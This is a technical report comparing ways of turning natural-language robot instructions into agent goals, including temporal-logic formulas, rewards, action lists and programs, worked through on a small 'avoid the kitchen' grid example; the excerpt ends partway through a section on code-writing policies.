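# From natural-language instructions to agent goals: intermediate formal languages compared with direct grounding in rewards and policies

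## The problem: from a sentence to an agent's goal

Instruction following is the problem of getting an artificial agent, such as a household robot or a character in a simulated world, to act on a request in ordinary language. The request is a sentence, but the methods that control agents need a formula, a list of actions, a numerical reward, or a vector of numbers that feeds a neural network. The system has to convert the sentence into one of these inputs and connect its words to actual rooms, objects and movements. Researchers call that connection grounding. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) places the methods on a spectrum from formal representations designed by hand to high-dimensional vectors that translate directly into low-level robot control.

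The example throughout this report is the instruction "go to the living room but avoid the kitchen". It names a destination and constrains the route, and the constraint causes most of the difficulty. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a doctoral dissertation on robots whose behaviour people can check, gives the example of a robot that carries a book to a sofa. A goal that describes only the final state, with the robot at the sofa, cannot require it to stay out of some region on the way.

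### The instruction on a small map

In this example, a corridor forms a square loop of sixteen cells. The agent starts at S, the kitchen is K and the living room is L.

```
.  .  .  .  .
.           .
.           .
.           .
S  .  K  .  L
```

Walking east along the bottom edge takes 4 steps and passes through the kitchen on the second. Going up the left side, across the top and down the right side takes 12 steps and avoids the kitchen.

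The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, write as a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states, here the sixteen cells the agent can stand in. A is the set of actions: north, east, south and west. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. On this map every move succeeds, though a real robot sometimes slips. R is the reward function, which gives a number to each step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

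r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose the reward is 1 for entering the living room, which ends the run, and 0 for everything else, with γ = 0.9. The short route then earns 0.9³, about 0.73, and the detour earns 0.9¹¹, about 0.31. The best policy goes through the kitchen because the reward does not depend on whether the agent enters it.

A penalty of size r for entering the kitchen keeps the agent out only if r is large enough. The agent would enter the kitchen on its second step, so the penalty lowers its return by 0.9r, and the detour gives a higher return only when r exceeds about 0.46. The agent cuts through with a penalty of 0.3 but goes round with 0.5. If a builder lengthens the detour to 20 steps, the threshold rises to about 0.66, and an agent facing the same penalty of 0.5 goes through the kitchen again, although the instruction has not changed. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent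 Task Specifications via GLTL*, object to rewards as task descriptions for this reason, and construct a small MDP in which no penalty of any size produces the intended behaviour.

### Temporal logic on the same map

Their alternative is a variant of linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for sequences of states. LTL formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are basic true-or-false statements about a state. This example needs only two, *kitchen* (the agent is in the kitchen) and *living_room* (the agent is in the living room). A labelling function gives the set of atomic propositions that are true in each state. On this map it is a lookup table with sixteen entries, but on a robot with a camera it is a detector, and detectors make mistakes. Research often avoids this difficulty. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) notes that nearly all deep reinforcement-learning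 methods based on formal languages rely on a labelling function that someone wrote by hand from the simulator's internal state.

Applied to a trajectory, the labelling function produces a sequence of sets. The short route gives ∅, ∅, {kitchen}, ∅, {living_room}. The detour gives twelve empty sets and then {living_room}. LTL formulas are true or false of such sequences. In the definitions that Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, use, the three operators that matter most here are these:

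- "Eventually φ", written ◇φ or F φ, requires φ to hold at some time, now or later.
- "Always φ", written □φ or G φ, requires φ to hold at every time from now on.
- "φ until ψ", written φ U ψ, requires ψ to hold at some time and φ to hold at every moment before that.

"Until" is the basic operator of the three. "Eventually φ" is short for "true until φ", and "always φ" is short for "not eventually not φ". LTL formulas apply to infinite sequences, so we assume an agent that has finished stays put and the last label repeats.

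The instruction becomes ◇living_room ∧ □¬kitchen, where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The detour satisfies both halves of this formula, while the short route satisfies only the first.

Another formula seems just as natural. Littman and colleagues write tasks of this kind as ¬kitchen U living_room, which means "stay out of the kitchen until you reach the living room." The short route violates both formulas, and the detour satisfies both. The formulas differ when an agent takes the detour, waits in the living room and then moves two cells west into the kitchen, which satisfies the "until" formula but violates the "always" formula. From here on, we assume the person means the stricter "always" formula.

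### Four forms of one instruction

A formula is only one of the things the sentence can turn into before it affects behaviour.

| Form | What the instruction becomes | What the system still needs |
|---|---|---|
| LTL formula | ◇living_room ∧ □¬kitchen | A labelling function, and a planner or learner that finds behaviour satisfying the formula |
| Action sequence | North four times, east four times, south four times | A controller that carries out each move |
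| Reward function | +1 for entering the living room, −1 for entering the kitchen, 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9 | A way to detect both rooms, and planning or reinforcement learning to find a policy |
| Input to a trained policy | The sentence itself, encoded as numbers, alongside the current camera image or position | Nothing more at run time, but beforehand a large amount of training on instructions and behaviour |

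Cohen and colleagues distinguish goal-based representations, which specify the desired state of the world but not how to reach it, from action-based ones, which specify the route but not the reason for it. In their example, "avoid the red room" can become the formula ¬red_room or a string of moves such as north, north, west, whose correctness depends on the geometry of the building. The same distinction applies to the table. If someone moves the kitchen to the top edge of the loop, the formula and the reward function are still right, but the twelve-move sequence now leads through the kitchen. How the trained policy would behave depends on what its training covered.

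### Direct grounding and restricted grammars

*RLang* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Spiegel and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a language for giving learning agents partial knowledge about their world, sorts earlier work on natural language into two groups. In the first, direct grounding, a system learns from data to map a sentence to a single type of function, such as a reward function or a policy. In *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019), for example, a deep neural network takes in a command and what the agent sees, and outputs a reward without an intermediate formula. Systems in the second group first translate the sentence into an intermediate representation. *RLang* gives sequences of primitive actions and LTL formulas as examples, and describes these representations as generally being restricted grammars, which are formal languages that allow a limited set of expressions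 and map easily onto the part of the decision problem the designer wants to specify. Under this classification, the first two rows of the table are translations and the last two are direct grounding.

The boundary between formal languages and rewards is blurry, because a reward function can itself be an expression in a formal language. *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities* (2017) describes earlier work by MacGlashan and colleagues that treated the reward function as a string of true-or-false functions, "much like a machine language", and used a machine-translation model to turn English into such strings. A related system, in *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* (2017), maps "Go up three spaces" to an action, goUp with the argument 3, and "Go to the red room" to the symbol agentInRoom with the argument roomIsRed. In the second case, a lookup table then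 fills in the particular room and a planner receives a finished reward function, so the system's output is both a reward and a sentence in a restricted grammar.

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues observe that methods based on LTL also ground their formulas in reward functions. Their examples of translation into LTL include a 2018 paper by Williams and colleagues whose title describes parsing language into "grounded reward functions". Cohen and colleagues likewise find that most systems mix symbols and learned vectors.

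A method uses an intermediate representation if it produces, between the sentence and the behaviour, an expression with a fixed meaning that a person or a program could examine before the agent moves. This test is better than classifying methods by the type of their final output. Under it, agentInRoom(roomIsRed) is an intermediate representation and the network of Fu and colleagues is not, even though both yield rewards. Quartey similarly says that which decisions can still be examined separately depends on whether the learned model supplies motor commands, skill choices, code or formal requirements.

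### Where the goal can go wrong

Errors can enter at four points between what a person wants and what an agent does: the person's wording, the translation, the grounding of symbols, and the planning or learning.

The wording of "Avoid the kitchen" does not settle whether the agent may go in later, or what it should do if someone has blocked the detour. Some people would want it to stay where it is, and others would rather it hurried through. The question about later visits does not show up in the table's reward function, because the run ends on arrival. A command can also be ambiguous about which part of it a phrase applies to. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". If the avoidance applies only to reaching C, a planner may accept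 a route to B that runs through A. If it applies to the whole task, the planner must reject that route.

Such gaps are common in requirements that engineers write for real robots. In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) built a catalogue of 22 standard mission patterns, each with a formula. Two of the researchers independently matched 436 natural-language requirements to these patterns. The catalogue could not express 66 of the requirements, and at least one of the two researchers flagged another 102 as ambiguous. Both considered the remaining 268 clear, but they chose the same patterns for only 112 of them, even though both were experts who had helped build the catalogue. The other 156 may not all be real disagreements, since different patterns may sometimes describe the same behaviour.

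Translation into a formula can lose or distort part of a sentence even when the sentence is clear. If the translator drops the second clause and returns ◇living_room, the formula is syntactically valid, but the agent takes the short route. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) classifies the errors in formulas that language models got wrong. The most common was a missing piece of the requirement, with 32 cases, followed by 29 badly formed propositions and 23 formulas that could be true even when the system violated the requirement. Only 2 were syntax errors, so a syntax checker would have caught almost none of them. Human experts make similar mistakes. Menghi and colleagues show that F(kitchen ∧ F office), which an expert might well write for "visit the kitchen and then the office", still allows the robot to visit the office first.

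A formula can be correct even when its symbol *kitchen* refers to the wrong part of the building. In an open-plan flat, the kitchen may have no clear boundary. If the labelling function fails to mark cell K as kitchen, an agent told to avoid the kitchen can walk through that cell without a violation appearing in the label sequence, and any monitor that uses the same labels will report success. Translation also depends on what the symbols stand for. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) gives the example of a sensor that must eventually calibrate after detecting an obstacle, and notes that choosing between two candidate formulas requires knowing which letter denotes calibration. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures of language-based agents come from poor grounding rather than poor optimisation, but gives no count to support this.

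Even with the right goal and the right labels, **planning or learning** may fail to find behaviour that achieves the goal. A learner may never have explored the top of the loop. A planner may rely on a model in which a door is open when it is shut. Some of these failures are visible, such as when a planner returns no plan because the formula is contradictory. *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (2023) marks certain commands as unsatisfiable, including one to go to a classroom and never visit it.

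A policy trained directly on instructions does not keep these four places apart, because translation, grounding and control all happen inside one network. If the agent enters the kitchen, an observer cannot easily tell whether the network missed the word "avoid", failed to recognise the kitchen, or never learned the detour. An intermediate representation makes faults easier to locate, though not necessarily rarer.

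### What reliability means

From here on, reliability means the probability that the agent's behaviour satisfies what the person meant. This is P(τ satisfies Φ), where τ is the trajectory the agent produces and Φ is the formula that captures the person's meaning. The probability is taken over the instructions and situations the agent encounters.

Papers on translation usually measure something narrower. Schön and colleagues define a translator's accuracy as the probability that its output is logically equivalent to the intended formula. An agent with an accurate translator is still unreliable if its kitchen detector is faulty. Small error rates also add up. If each of the four stages goes right 95% of the time, and failures are independent and always do harm, the whole chain works about 81% of the time. But some failures are harmless. An agent that received only ◇living_room will still do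 what the person wanted on a day when the kitchen door is locked, because it will have to take the detour.

Success rates for agents need the same care, because a test that checks only whether the agent reached the living room counts the 4-step route as a success.

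## The case for translating instructions into temporal logic

*Sequence-to-Sequence Language Grounding of Non-Markovian Task Specifications* (Gopalan, Arumugam and colleagues, 2018) opens with the instruction "go to the living room but avoid the kitchen", which someone might give a wheeled robot to keep it from scuffing the floor. The paper compares three things a system could turn such an instruction into.

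| Criterion | Action sequence | Goal state | LTL formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still right in another building | No | Yes | Yes |
| Length | Grows with the route | Can stay short | Can stay short |
| Constrains the route | Yes | Not easily | Often |
| Cost of planning | None | Efficient methods exist | Doubly exponential in the formula's length at worst |

Planning with LTL takes more computation than with the other two. Gopalan and colleagues say the amount is usually lower in practice, and they accept it because they want instructions that constrain the route and still work in a new building or when an action sometimes fails.

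Supporters also point out that a formula has exactly one meaning, while the English sentence may have several. A program can check whether the label sequence of a run satisfies the formula. If a planner searches every possible route and none satisfies the formula, it can reject the task before the robot moves. *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (2023) cites the guarantees of LTL planners as an advantage over having a language model write the robot's program directly.

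Those guarantees have conditions. In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) generate controllers that, given a model of the robot, are certain to achieve the task only in a class of admissible environments.

### From the sentence to a formula

The 2023 paper's system, Lang2LTL, gets from the sentence to a formula in four steps.

1. **Find the referring expressions.** A language model picks out the phrases that refer to places, here "the living room" and "the kitchen".
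2. **Ground them and insert placeholders.** The system has a database of landmarks, each with an identifier, a description and a function that tests whether the robot is there. It converts the phrases and the descriptions into vectors and matches each phrase to the landmark with the most similar vector. The sentence becomes "go to A but avoid B".
3. **Translate the lifted sentence.** A second language model turns it into the lifted formula ◇A ∧ □¬B.
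4. **Restore the names.** Substituting the identifiers gives ◇living_room ∧ □¬kitchen.

Replacing landmark names with placeholders simplifies translation. The translator needs at most ten operators and five placeholders, however many landmarks a city has. If it has learned to translate "go to the bank but avoid the café", it can also translate a sentence about a kitchen with the same structure, since both become "go to A but avoid B".

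The matching step can still make errors that don't show in the formula. If two landmarks have the same description, such as two branches of Starbucks, Lang2LTL picks one at random. It also ignores pronouns, so it would miss the second reference to the kitchen in "find the kitchen and stay out of it".

### Two readings of "avoid"

Step 3 hides a decision, because the instruction fits both of the formulas from the previous section:

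- No kitchen ever: ◇living_room ∧ □¬kitchen
- No kitchen until arrival: ¬kitchen U living_room

Lang2LTL's library of 15 formula patterns distinguishes "global avoidance", □¬p, from "past avoidance", ¬a W b. W is "weak until", which does not require b ever to happen, so an agent that never leaves its starting cell satisfies ¬kitchen W living_room. Adding ◇living_room requires the agent to reach the living room eventually and makes the formula equivalent to the ordinary "until" version.

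The library's sample sentence for past avoidance contains "till" and its sample for global avoidance contains "never", but the kitchen instruction contains neither word. A translator that outputs a single formula therefore has to choose a reading, even if nobody notices the choice. Supporters can fairly count this as an advantage, because the formula records the choice where someone can inspect it. A list of twelve moves around the loop would fit both readings, so it would not show which one was chosen. Whether people read such formulas correctly is a separate empirical question.

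### From the formula to a route

A planner that sees only the agent's current cell cannot enforce either formula. An agent standing in the living room looks the same whether it came round the loop or through the kitchen. The planner needs some memory of the route, and a Büchi automaton supplies it. This is a finite machine that reads the label sequence one set at a time and changes state as it goes. It accepts an infinite sequence if it keeps returning to an accepting state. For "no kitchen ever", three states are enough, with the asterisk marking the accepting one:

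```
    neither room                       not kitchen
       +-----+                           +-----+
       |     v                           |     v
--> (q0: on the way) --living room--> (q1: arrived)*
           |                                |
        kitchen                          kitchen
           |                                |
           +--------> (q2: failed) <--------+
                         |    ^
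                         +----+
                        anything
```

The automaton for "no kitchen until arrival" differs by one arrow. When it reads *kitchen* in q1, it stays in q1 instead of moving to q2.

The planner then searches over pairs of a map state and an automaton state, of which there are 16 × 3 = 48 here. One pair leads to another if the agent can step from the first cell to the second and the second cell's labels move the automaton from the first state to the second. *LTLCodeGen* (Rabiei, Kumar A.R. and colleagues, 2025) builds such a graph from a map that a robot makes with its camera and range sensor, and searches it with A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm.

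On the example map, the search starts at (S, q0). Two steps east bring the agent to (K, q2), where it can no longer succeed because no arrow leaves q2. Continuing to the living room gives (L, q2), which is a different pair from (L, q1). If the agent goes north instead, it stays in q0 until it reaches (L, q1) on the twelfth step, and the planner returns this route. The planner would also return a 20-step detour if that were the shortest one available, because there is no penalty to weigh against the extra distance. If actions have uncertain results, the same pairs become the states of a larger MDP, called a product MDP, and the planner computes a policy for it.

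The two readings also differ in when a planner may stop. Rabiei and colleagues assume co-safe formulas, which a finite run can satisfy regardless of what happens afterward. "No kitchen until arrival" is co-safe because nothing the agent does after arriving can undo its success, but "no kitchen ever" is not, since no finite run proves that the agent will stay out forever. On the example map the plan works anyway, because the agent stays put after arriving. But if the person next asks for a glass of water, the system has to carry the prohibition over into the new task, or it will have enforced only "no kitchen until arrival".

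Gopalan and colleagues ran into a related problem in simulation. They planned with geometric LTL, a variant proposed by Littman and colleagues in which each operator applies only for a random number of steps drawn from a geometric distribution. This lets ordinary MDP planners handle the formula. They told a simulated robot to move every block that was not red into a bin. It left the red blocks alone at first, but began to pick them up after about five to ten blocks had been revealed on the table, because the planner enforced the restriction only for a limited time. A higher discount factor would have made the restriction last longer but slowed planning.

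### When no route exists

If someone blocks a cell on the top edge of the loop, the search runs out of pairs without reaching q1, and the planner reports that the task is impossible. The reward-based agent on the same map would not report this. It would go through the kitchen, because even with a penalty of 0.5 for entering, the short route has a return of about 0.28, which is more than the zero it would get for staying put.

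A task can be impossible everywhere or only in a particular environment. In a demonstration with a four-legged robot, *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* included 12 commands that the robot could not carry out, and the robot correctly aborted all of them. Some of the commands contradict themselves, like the classroom command mentioned earlier. "Find the kitchen counter, in addition avoid the doorway" is consistent, so the layout or the robot's starting position must have made it impossible.

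When a robot cannot carry out a command, telling the user only that no plan exists is not much help. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, by Raman, Lignos and colleagues, presents one of the first systems to explain such failures in ordinary language. A longer paper from the same group, *Provably correct reactive control from natural language*, by Lignos, Raman and colleagues, describes how the explanations are produced. As the system translates a command into logic, it builds a "generation tree" that records which words or unstated assumptions each piece of the formula came from. If the task is impossible, the system finds a minimal set of conflicting pieces and uses the tree to trace them back to the user's words. During a run, it can also use the tree to tell the user which goal the robot's current action serves.

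These reports are about the formula, though, which may be stricter than what the person wanted. Rabiei and colleagues tested their planner on game maps with instructions of the form "complete objective 1, then objective 2, then objective 3". On some maps, the only way to the first objective ran through the location of a later one. The generated formula forbade that, so the planner found no route, but someone giving such an instruction might well not mind the character crossing a later location early. Lang2LTL's pattern library covers both readings. ◇(p₁ ∧ ◇p₂), the form of the earlier kitchen-and-office example, allows early visits to p₂, while ◇p₂ ∧ (¬p₂ U p₁) forbids them. When a planner reports that an instruction is impossible, the cause can therefore be that the translator chose the wrong pattern.

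### How systems came to translate free English

Early systems avoided ambiguity by restricting what users could write. Kress-Gazit and her collaborators developed structured English, a small grammar whose sentences a parser converts into LTL. It covers goals, conditions, safety requirements and a few prepositions such as "between" and "near". Lignos and colleagues point out that users still had to understand many details of the logic to write a working specification.

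Their own system accepts free English. A general-purpose parser finds the structure of the sentence and restores the unspoken subject of a command ("you"). VerbNet, a database of verbs, then groups "carry", "lug" and "haul" under one sense and lists its roles, such as the thing carried and the destination. Hand-written rules turn the result into formulas. The system needs no training on robot commands, and the same input always gives the same output, but someone has to extend the rules for each new type of command.

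Gopalan and colleagues replaced the rules with a neural network that learns to translate English into LTL from examples. To collect the examples, they showed online workers pictures of a route to take and a route to avoid, and asked for an instruction. The workers tended to describe the permitted route, often writing something like "go to the green room through the blue room" when the researchers had in mind "go to the green room and avoid the yellow room". The researchers had to relabel those sentences by hand. They then expanded the navigation data by swapping colour words, which gave 3,382 commands but only 39 different formulas.

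The network translated about 95% of test commands correctly when it had seen their formulas in training. Accuracy dropped when the researchers held some formulas out of training, and they called generalisation to new formulas an open challenge. Some of the incorrect translations had the correct structure but swapped the places. On the example map, one such mistake would be ◇kitchen ∧ □¬living_room, which sends the agent to the kitchen, the room it should avoid.

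One of their published formulas also seems not to match its instruction. They translate "go to the blue room but avoid the red room" as ◇B ∧ ¬□R, but under the usual definitions ¬□R means only that the agent is outside the red room at some point. The equivalent formula for the kitchen, ◇living_room ∧ ¬□kitchen, is true of the 4-step route even though that route goes through the kitchen. A formula's single meaning is therefore an advantage only if it is what the writer intended. The error may be only a misprint, but if the training data contained it, a translator would have scored full marks for reproducing it.

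#### Learning without formulas

Writing correct formulas for thousands of sentences is slow and needs expertise. *Grounding Language to Non-Markovian Tasks with No Supervision of Task Specifications* (Patel, Pavlick and Tellex, 2020) therefore trains a translation network on sentences paired with trajectories. The network outputs a formula, and a program gives it a reward of 1 if the trajectory satisfies the formula and 0 if not.

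The check uses a procedure called progression, which updates the formula after each observation so that it describes what remains to be done. The rule for "until" is

prog(σ, φ U ψ) = prog(σ, ψ) ∨ (prog(σ, φ) ∧ φ U ψ)

where σ is the set of propositions that are true now. Either ψ holds and the task is finished, or φ holds and the same task remains. Take ¬kitchen U living_room. Along the detour, every empty label set leaves the formula as it was, and {living_room} turns it into "true", for a reward of 1. On the short route, {kitchen} turns it into "false", for a reward of 0. "Always" formulas never progress to "true", so the program simply checks that the constraint holds at every step.

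The reward alone never penalizes the translator for dropping a clause, because any trajectory that satisfies a formula also satisfies every weaker one. If the person's sentence is paired with the detour as its trajectory, ◇living_room also gets a reward of 1, because the detour reaches the living room. Both readings of "avoid" get 1 as well.

Patel and colleagues compared an agent that translates instructions into formulas with a network that maps sentences directly to actions, using a standard set of indoor route instructions. On single sentences, the action network reached the right end point more often, 71% of the time against 67% for the formula-based agent. On the 476 sentences containing words such as "until" and "always", the formula-based agent followed the intended path more closely, differing from it by 1.27 edits on average, against 3.91 for the action network. This is consistent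 with formulas helping mainly with constraints on the route.

#### Pretrained language models

Lang2LTL returned to annotated formulas, but built on language models that had already learned a great deal of English. Its training set pairs 49,655 sentences with variants of 47 lifted formulas. In the robot demonstration, it handled 52 of 58 commands correctly, including 12 it rightly refused. Code as Policies, in which a language model writes a Python program for the robot, produced acceptable behaviour on 23 of those 52. The comparison somewhat favours Lang2LTL, because its translator had extra training on 120,000 similar combined sentences, while Code as Policies worked from a handful of examples in its prompt. But Code as Policies had ready-made functions for travelling to a place and avoiding others.

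Lang2LTL was still weakest on new formulas. It carried out "go to wooden bookshelf at least five times" but failed on "visit counter at least six times", which Code as Policies completed. When the researchers held out entire types of formula, accuracy fell for every model they tried, and most for the fine-tuned models.

### Restricting what the translator can output

A language model that writes a formula one symbol at a time can omit a bracket or leave an operator without an argument. Recent translators prevent all or nearly all of these errors by restricting what the model can produce.

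English, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, apply the grammar at every step. Their base model has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, but at any point in a formula only between 1 and 20 of them can legally come next. After "eventually", for instance, a place name is legal and "and" is not. The model gives each token v a score z_v, and the method sets the score of every illegal token to minus infinity before converting scores into probabilities:

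p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u), summing over the legal tokens u only

Patel and colleagues had already used a similar filter when generating formulas, as had Lang2LTL. English and colleagues also apply the filter during training, so the model doesn't have to learn to avoid symbols that the grammar would block anyway. A second model labels the words that refer to each proposition, including pronouns. In "Redirect the asset near 24th avenue. Follow if it leaves there", it gives "asset" and "it" the same label, and likewise "24th avenue" and "there".

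The filter doesn't change the relative probabilities of legal symbols. Suppose the correct symbol after "◇living_room ∧" is "always", but the model gives "always" a probability of 0.2, "eventually" 0.5 and illegal symbols 0.3. Filtering raises the first two to 0.29 and 0.71, so the model still picks "eventually". The method also depends heavily on having training examples from the data set it is tested on. Its accuracy on one data set was 99% after training on examples from it, and 21% after training only on two others.

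LTLCodeGen takes advantage of the fact that language models have seen far more Python than temporal logic. The model writes a short program that calls a function for each operator, and running the program prints the formula. For the kitchen example the program would look like this:

```python
reach = ltl_eventually(ap("living_room"))
avoid = ltl_always(ltl_not(ap("kitchen")))
return ltl_and(reach, avoid)
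```

If Python reports an error, the system passes the message back to the model for another attempt. Rabiei and colleagues tested this on 45 robot tasks with two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and neither produced any syntax errors. When the models wrote LTL directly, syntax errors ruined 2 of the 15 tasks with ordering constraints for GPT-4o and 9 for GPT-4o-mini.

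But GPT-4o-mini's valid formulas had the wrong meaning in 11 of those 15 tasks. It also failed all ten deliberately vague requests, such as one from someone with no date on Valentine's Day who wants to watch a romantic comedy, while GPT-4o failed three. When GPT-4o was not asked to explain the instruction in a comment before writing code, its success on the ordering tasks fell from 100% to 60%.

Schön and colleagues (November 2026) translate instructions with a small classifier instead of a text generator. The classifier reads the instruction and answers fixed questions by choosing from a list of options. Four questions would be enough for the kitchen example: whether the robot must visit somewhere, which place, whether it must avoid somewhere, and which place. A fixed program called a renderer then joins the answers into ◇living_room ∧ □¬kitchen. Every combination of answers gives a valid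 formula. The classifier answers all the questions in one pass, which takes about a second on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. However, large cloud models were more accurate on all three of the paper's benchmarks.

A question list can only produce formulas that its designers anticipated. Schön and colleagues point out that the translator's accuracy therefore cannot exceed the probability that its possible outputs include the intended formula or an equivalent one. On one benchmark, their list covered 674 of 678 reference formulas but accuracy was 80%, so nearly all the errors there came from wrong answers to the questions rather than missing patterns.

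Nested formulas would need too many patterns to list, so a variant builds each formula from the top down by asking which symbol goes in each open position. The kitchen formula takes four rounds, which add "and", then "eventually" and "always", then *living_room* and "not", and finally *kitchen*. An early wrong choice affects everything below it.

The list of questions also determines whether the designer or the classifier chooses between the two readings of "avoid". In the four-question version, "avoid" always becomes □¬a, so the designer has chosen "no kitchen ever" before any user speaks. If the designer adds a separate "avoid until" pattern, the classifier has to choose, using a sentence that doesn't indicate which reading is meant.

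## The case for translating instructions into actions, programs or planning problems

A temporal-logic formula describes which runs are acceptable, but a planner still has to find one. Other systems translate the instruction into something closer to the robot's controls: a list of moves, a program that calls the robot's skills, or a planning problem built from the actions it can take. Supporters like this output because a person can follow it step by step, and engineers already know the robot can perform each step.

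The original loop has only one route that avoids the kitchen, so a robot that loses that route has nothing to fall back on. Suppose the building also has a passage across the middle, with a door, D, halfway along it:

```
.  .  .  .  .
.           .
.  .  D  .  .
.           .
S  .  K  .  L
```

The best route that avoids the kitchen now takes 8 steps: two north, four east through the door and two south. If someone locks the door, the 12-step route along the top is still open.

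### Moves and small control languages

The simplest translation is the list of 8 moves. Anyone with a map can check it, and the robot needs no planner to carry it out. But the list contains no conditional checks, so when the door is locked, the robot goes north twice and east once, and then every remaining move runs into the door or a wall. It ends up one cell west of the door, although an open route exists.

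A small control language can include tests and loops as well as actions. In *Learning to Parse Natural Language Commands to a Robot Control System*, Matuszek, Herbst and colleagues defined Robot Control Language (RCL), whose roughly two dozen terms let a robot move, turn, repeat an action and check what kind of place lies ahead. They trained a parser on English route instructions paired with RCL programs. In RCL, "Go to the third junction and take a right" becomes a loop that runs three times, followed by a turn.

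RCL has terms for rooms, hallways and junctions in general but no names for particular rooms, so it cannot express "avoid the kitchen". The person has to describe the route instead: go to the junction and turn right, go to the next junction and turn right, then continue until you reach a room. For an agent that starts out facing north, that becomes:

```
(do-sequentially
  (do-until (junction current-loc) (move-to forward-loc))  ; first junction
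  (turn-right)
  (move-to forward-loc)                                    ; step off it
  (do-until (junction current-loc) (move-to forward-loc))  ; second junction
  (turn-right)
  (do-until (room current-loc) (move-to forward-loc)))     ; living room
```

The robot can follow this program without a map, which the LTL planners in the previous section needed, and the program still works if the passage is made longer. Matuszek and colleagues tested their system in a simulated building that the robot explored as it went. The robot followed the described route for 66% of one-sentence descriptions and 49% of longer ones, which averaged five sentences. It did not try to recover from surprises such as a missing left turn, so a locked door would have ended the run.

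People also leave out steps that seem obvious. Someone who says "go down the blue hall" may not mention turning to face it. Artzi and Zettlemoyer (2013), in *Weakly Supervised Learning of Semantic Parsers for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, deal with this by translating each sentence into constraints on an action. "Move forward twice to the chair" describes a move that goes forward, has length two and ends at the chair. A program then searches for a sequence of left turns, right turns and forward moves that meets the constraints, and it can insert a few unmentioned actions. In cross-validation, the system carried out 59% of multi-sentence instructions correctly with these insertions and 38% without them.

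Artzi and Zettlemoyer trained the parser without annotated constraints, using only the sentence, the starting position and either the correct route or the correct final position. Final positions worked almost as well as full routes, giving 78% accuracy on single test sentences compared with 79%. For the kitchen instruction, though, a check on the final position would accept the route through the kitchen.

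The system in *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Langford and Artzi, 2017) also outputs primitive actions, but it chooses them one at a time. At each step, a neural network receives the instruction, recent camera images and its own last action, then either moves one of 20 blocks in one of four directions or stops, which makes 81 possible actions. Nobody can inspect a plan before the agent moves, so this is a directly trained policy rather than a translation. Receiving its last action as input helps the agent avoid repeating a move blocked by an obstacle, an adjustment that a fixed list of actions cannot make. The agent was less reliable at stopping when it should. On development data it used all 40 permitted steps 55% of the time, while the demonstrations averaged about 15.

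### Requests for actions and requests for outcomes

"Go three steps south" specifies actions, while "take the chair to the green room" specifies an outcome. Translating the first into a goal state would let a planner reach the same cell by another route. A list of moves for the second would fail if someone had shifted the chair. How often people give each kind of instruction depends on the setting. Misra and colleagues sampled 100 instructions from the block-moving data and found that 92 described the final arrangement rather than the path.

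The system in *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* handles both kinds of request, using the function-and-argument outputs described in the first section. The robot runs goUp and three similar functions directly, while agentInRoom and blockInRoom go to a planner. When the neural network selects a function, it therefore also classifies the request.

The paper compares two designs against an earlier network that treated every combination of function and argument as a separate label. One design encodes the sentence once and uses the result to choose both the function and the argument. The other encodes it twice, with a separate network for each choice. The paper also tests combinations missing from the training data. For example, a network trained on "up 3" and "down 4" might have to produce "up 4".

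| Design | Requests for actions | Requests for outcomes | New action combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per combination | 95.8% | 87.2% | 0% |
| Shared encoding | 96.6% | 87.9% | 20.2% |
| Separate encodings | 97.0% | 84.9% | 97.0% |

The earlier network could not output a label it had never seen. The shared encoding mostly fell back on familiar combinations, while the separate encodings handled new combinations almost perfectly. The differences on outcomes mean little, because the test had only 86 such sentences and the best and worst designs differed by only about three sentences.

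The task was also small, with 17 combinations for actions and 6 for outcomes, and the test map was the same as the training map. None of the networks could handle "Go up three steps, then down two steps, then left five steps" unless someone split it up first. The paper also includes an example that fits neither kind of instruction, "go to the blue room, but avoid going through the red hallway". The kitchen instruction has the same form. Its closest available translation is agentInRoom with the living room as the argument, and a planner given only this goal takes the 4-step route through the kitchen.

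### Programs that call skills

A program can specify both actions and outcomes because it can move the robot and then test what happened. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a language model write such programs in Python. The prompt lists the available perception and control functions and gives examples of commands with matching code. For "move rightwards until you see the apple", the model writes a loop that moves the robot right until the object detector finds an apple. If the model calls a function that doesn't exist, the system prompts it to write that function too.

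Suppose the robot has a function that finds the shortest route and another that moves it to a neighbouring cell and returns False if the move fails. The kitchen instruction could then become:

```python
# go to the living room but avoid the kitchen.
for cell in find_route("living room", avoid=["kitchen"]):
    move_to(cell)
```

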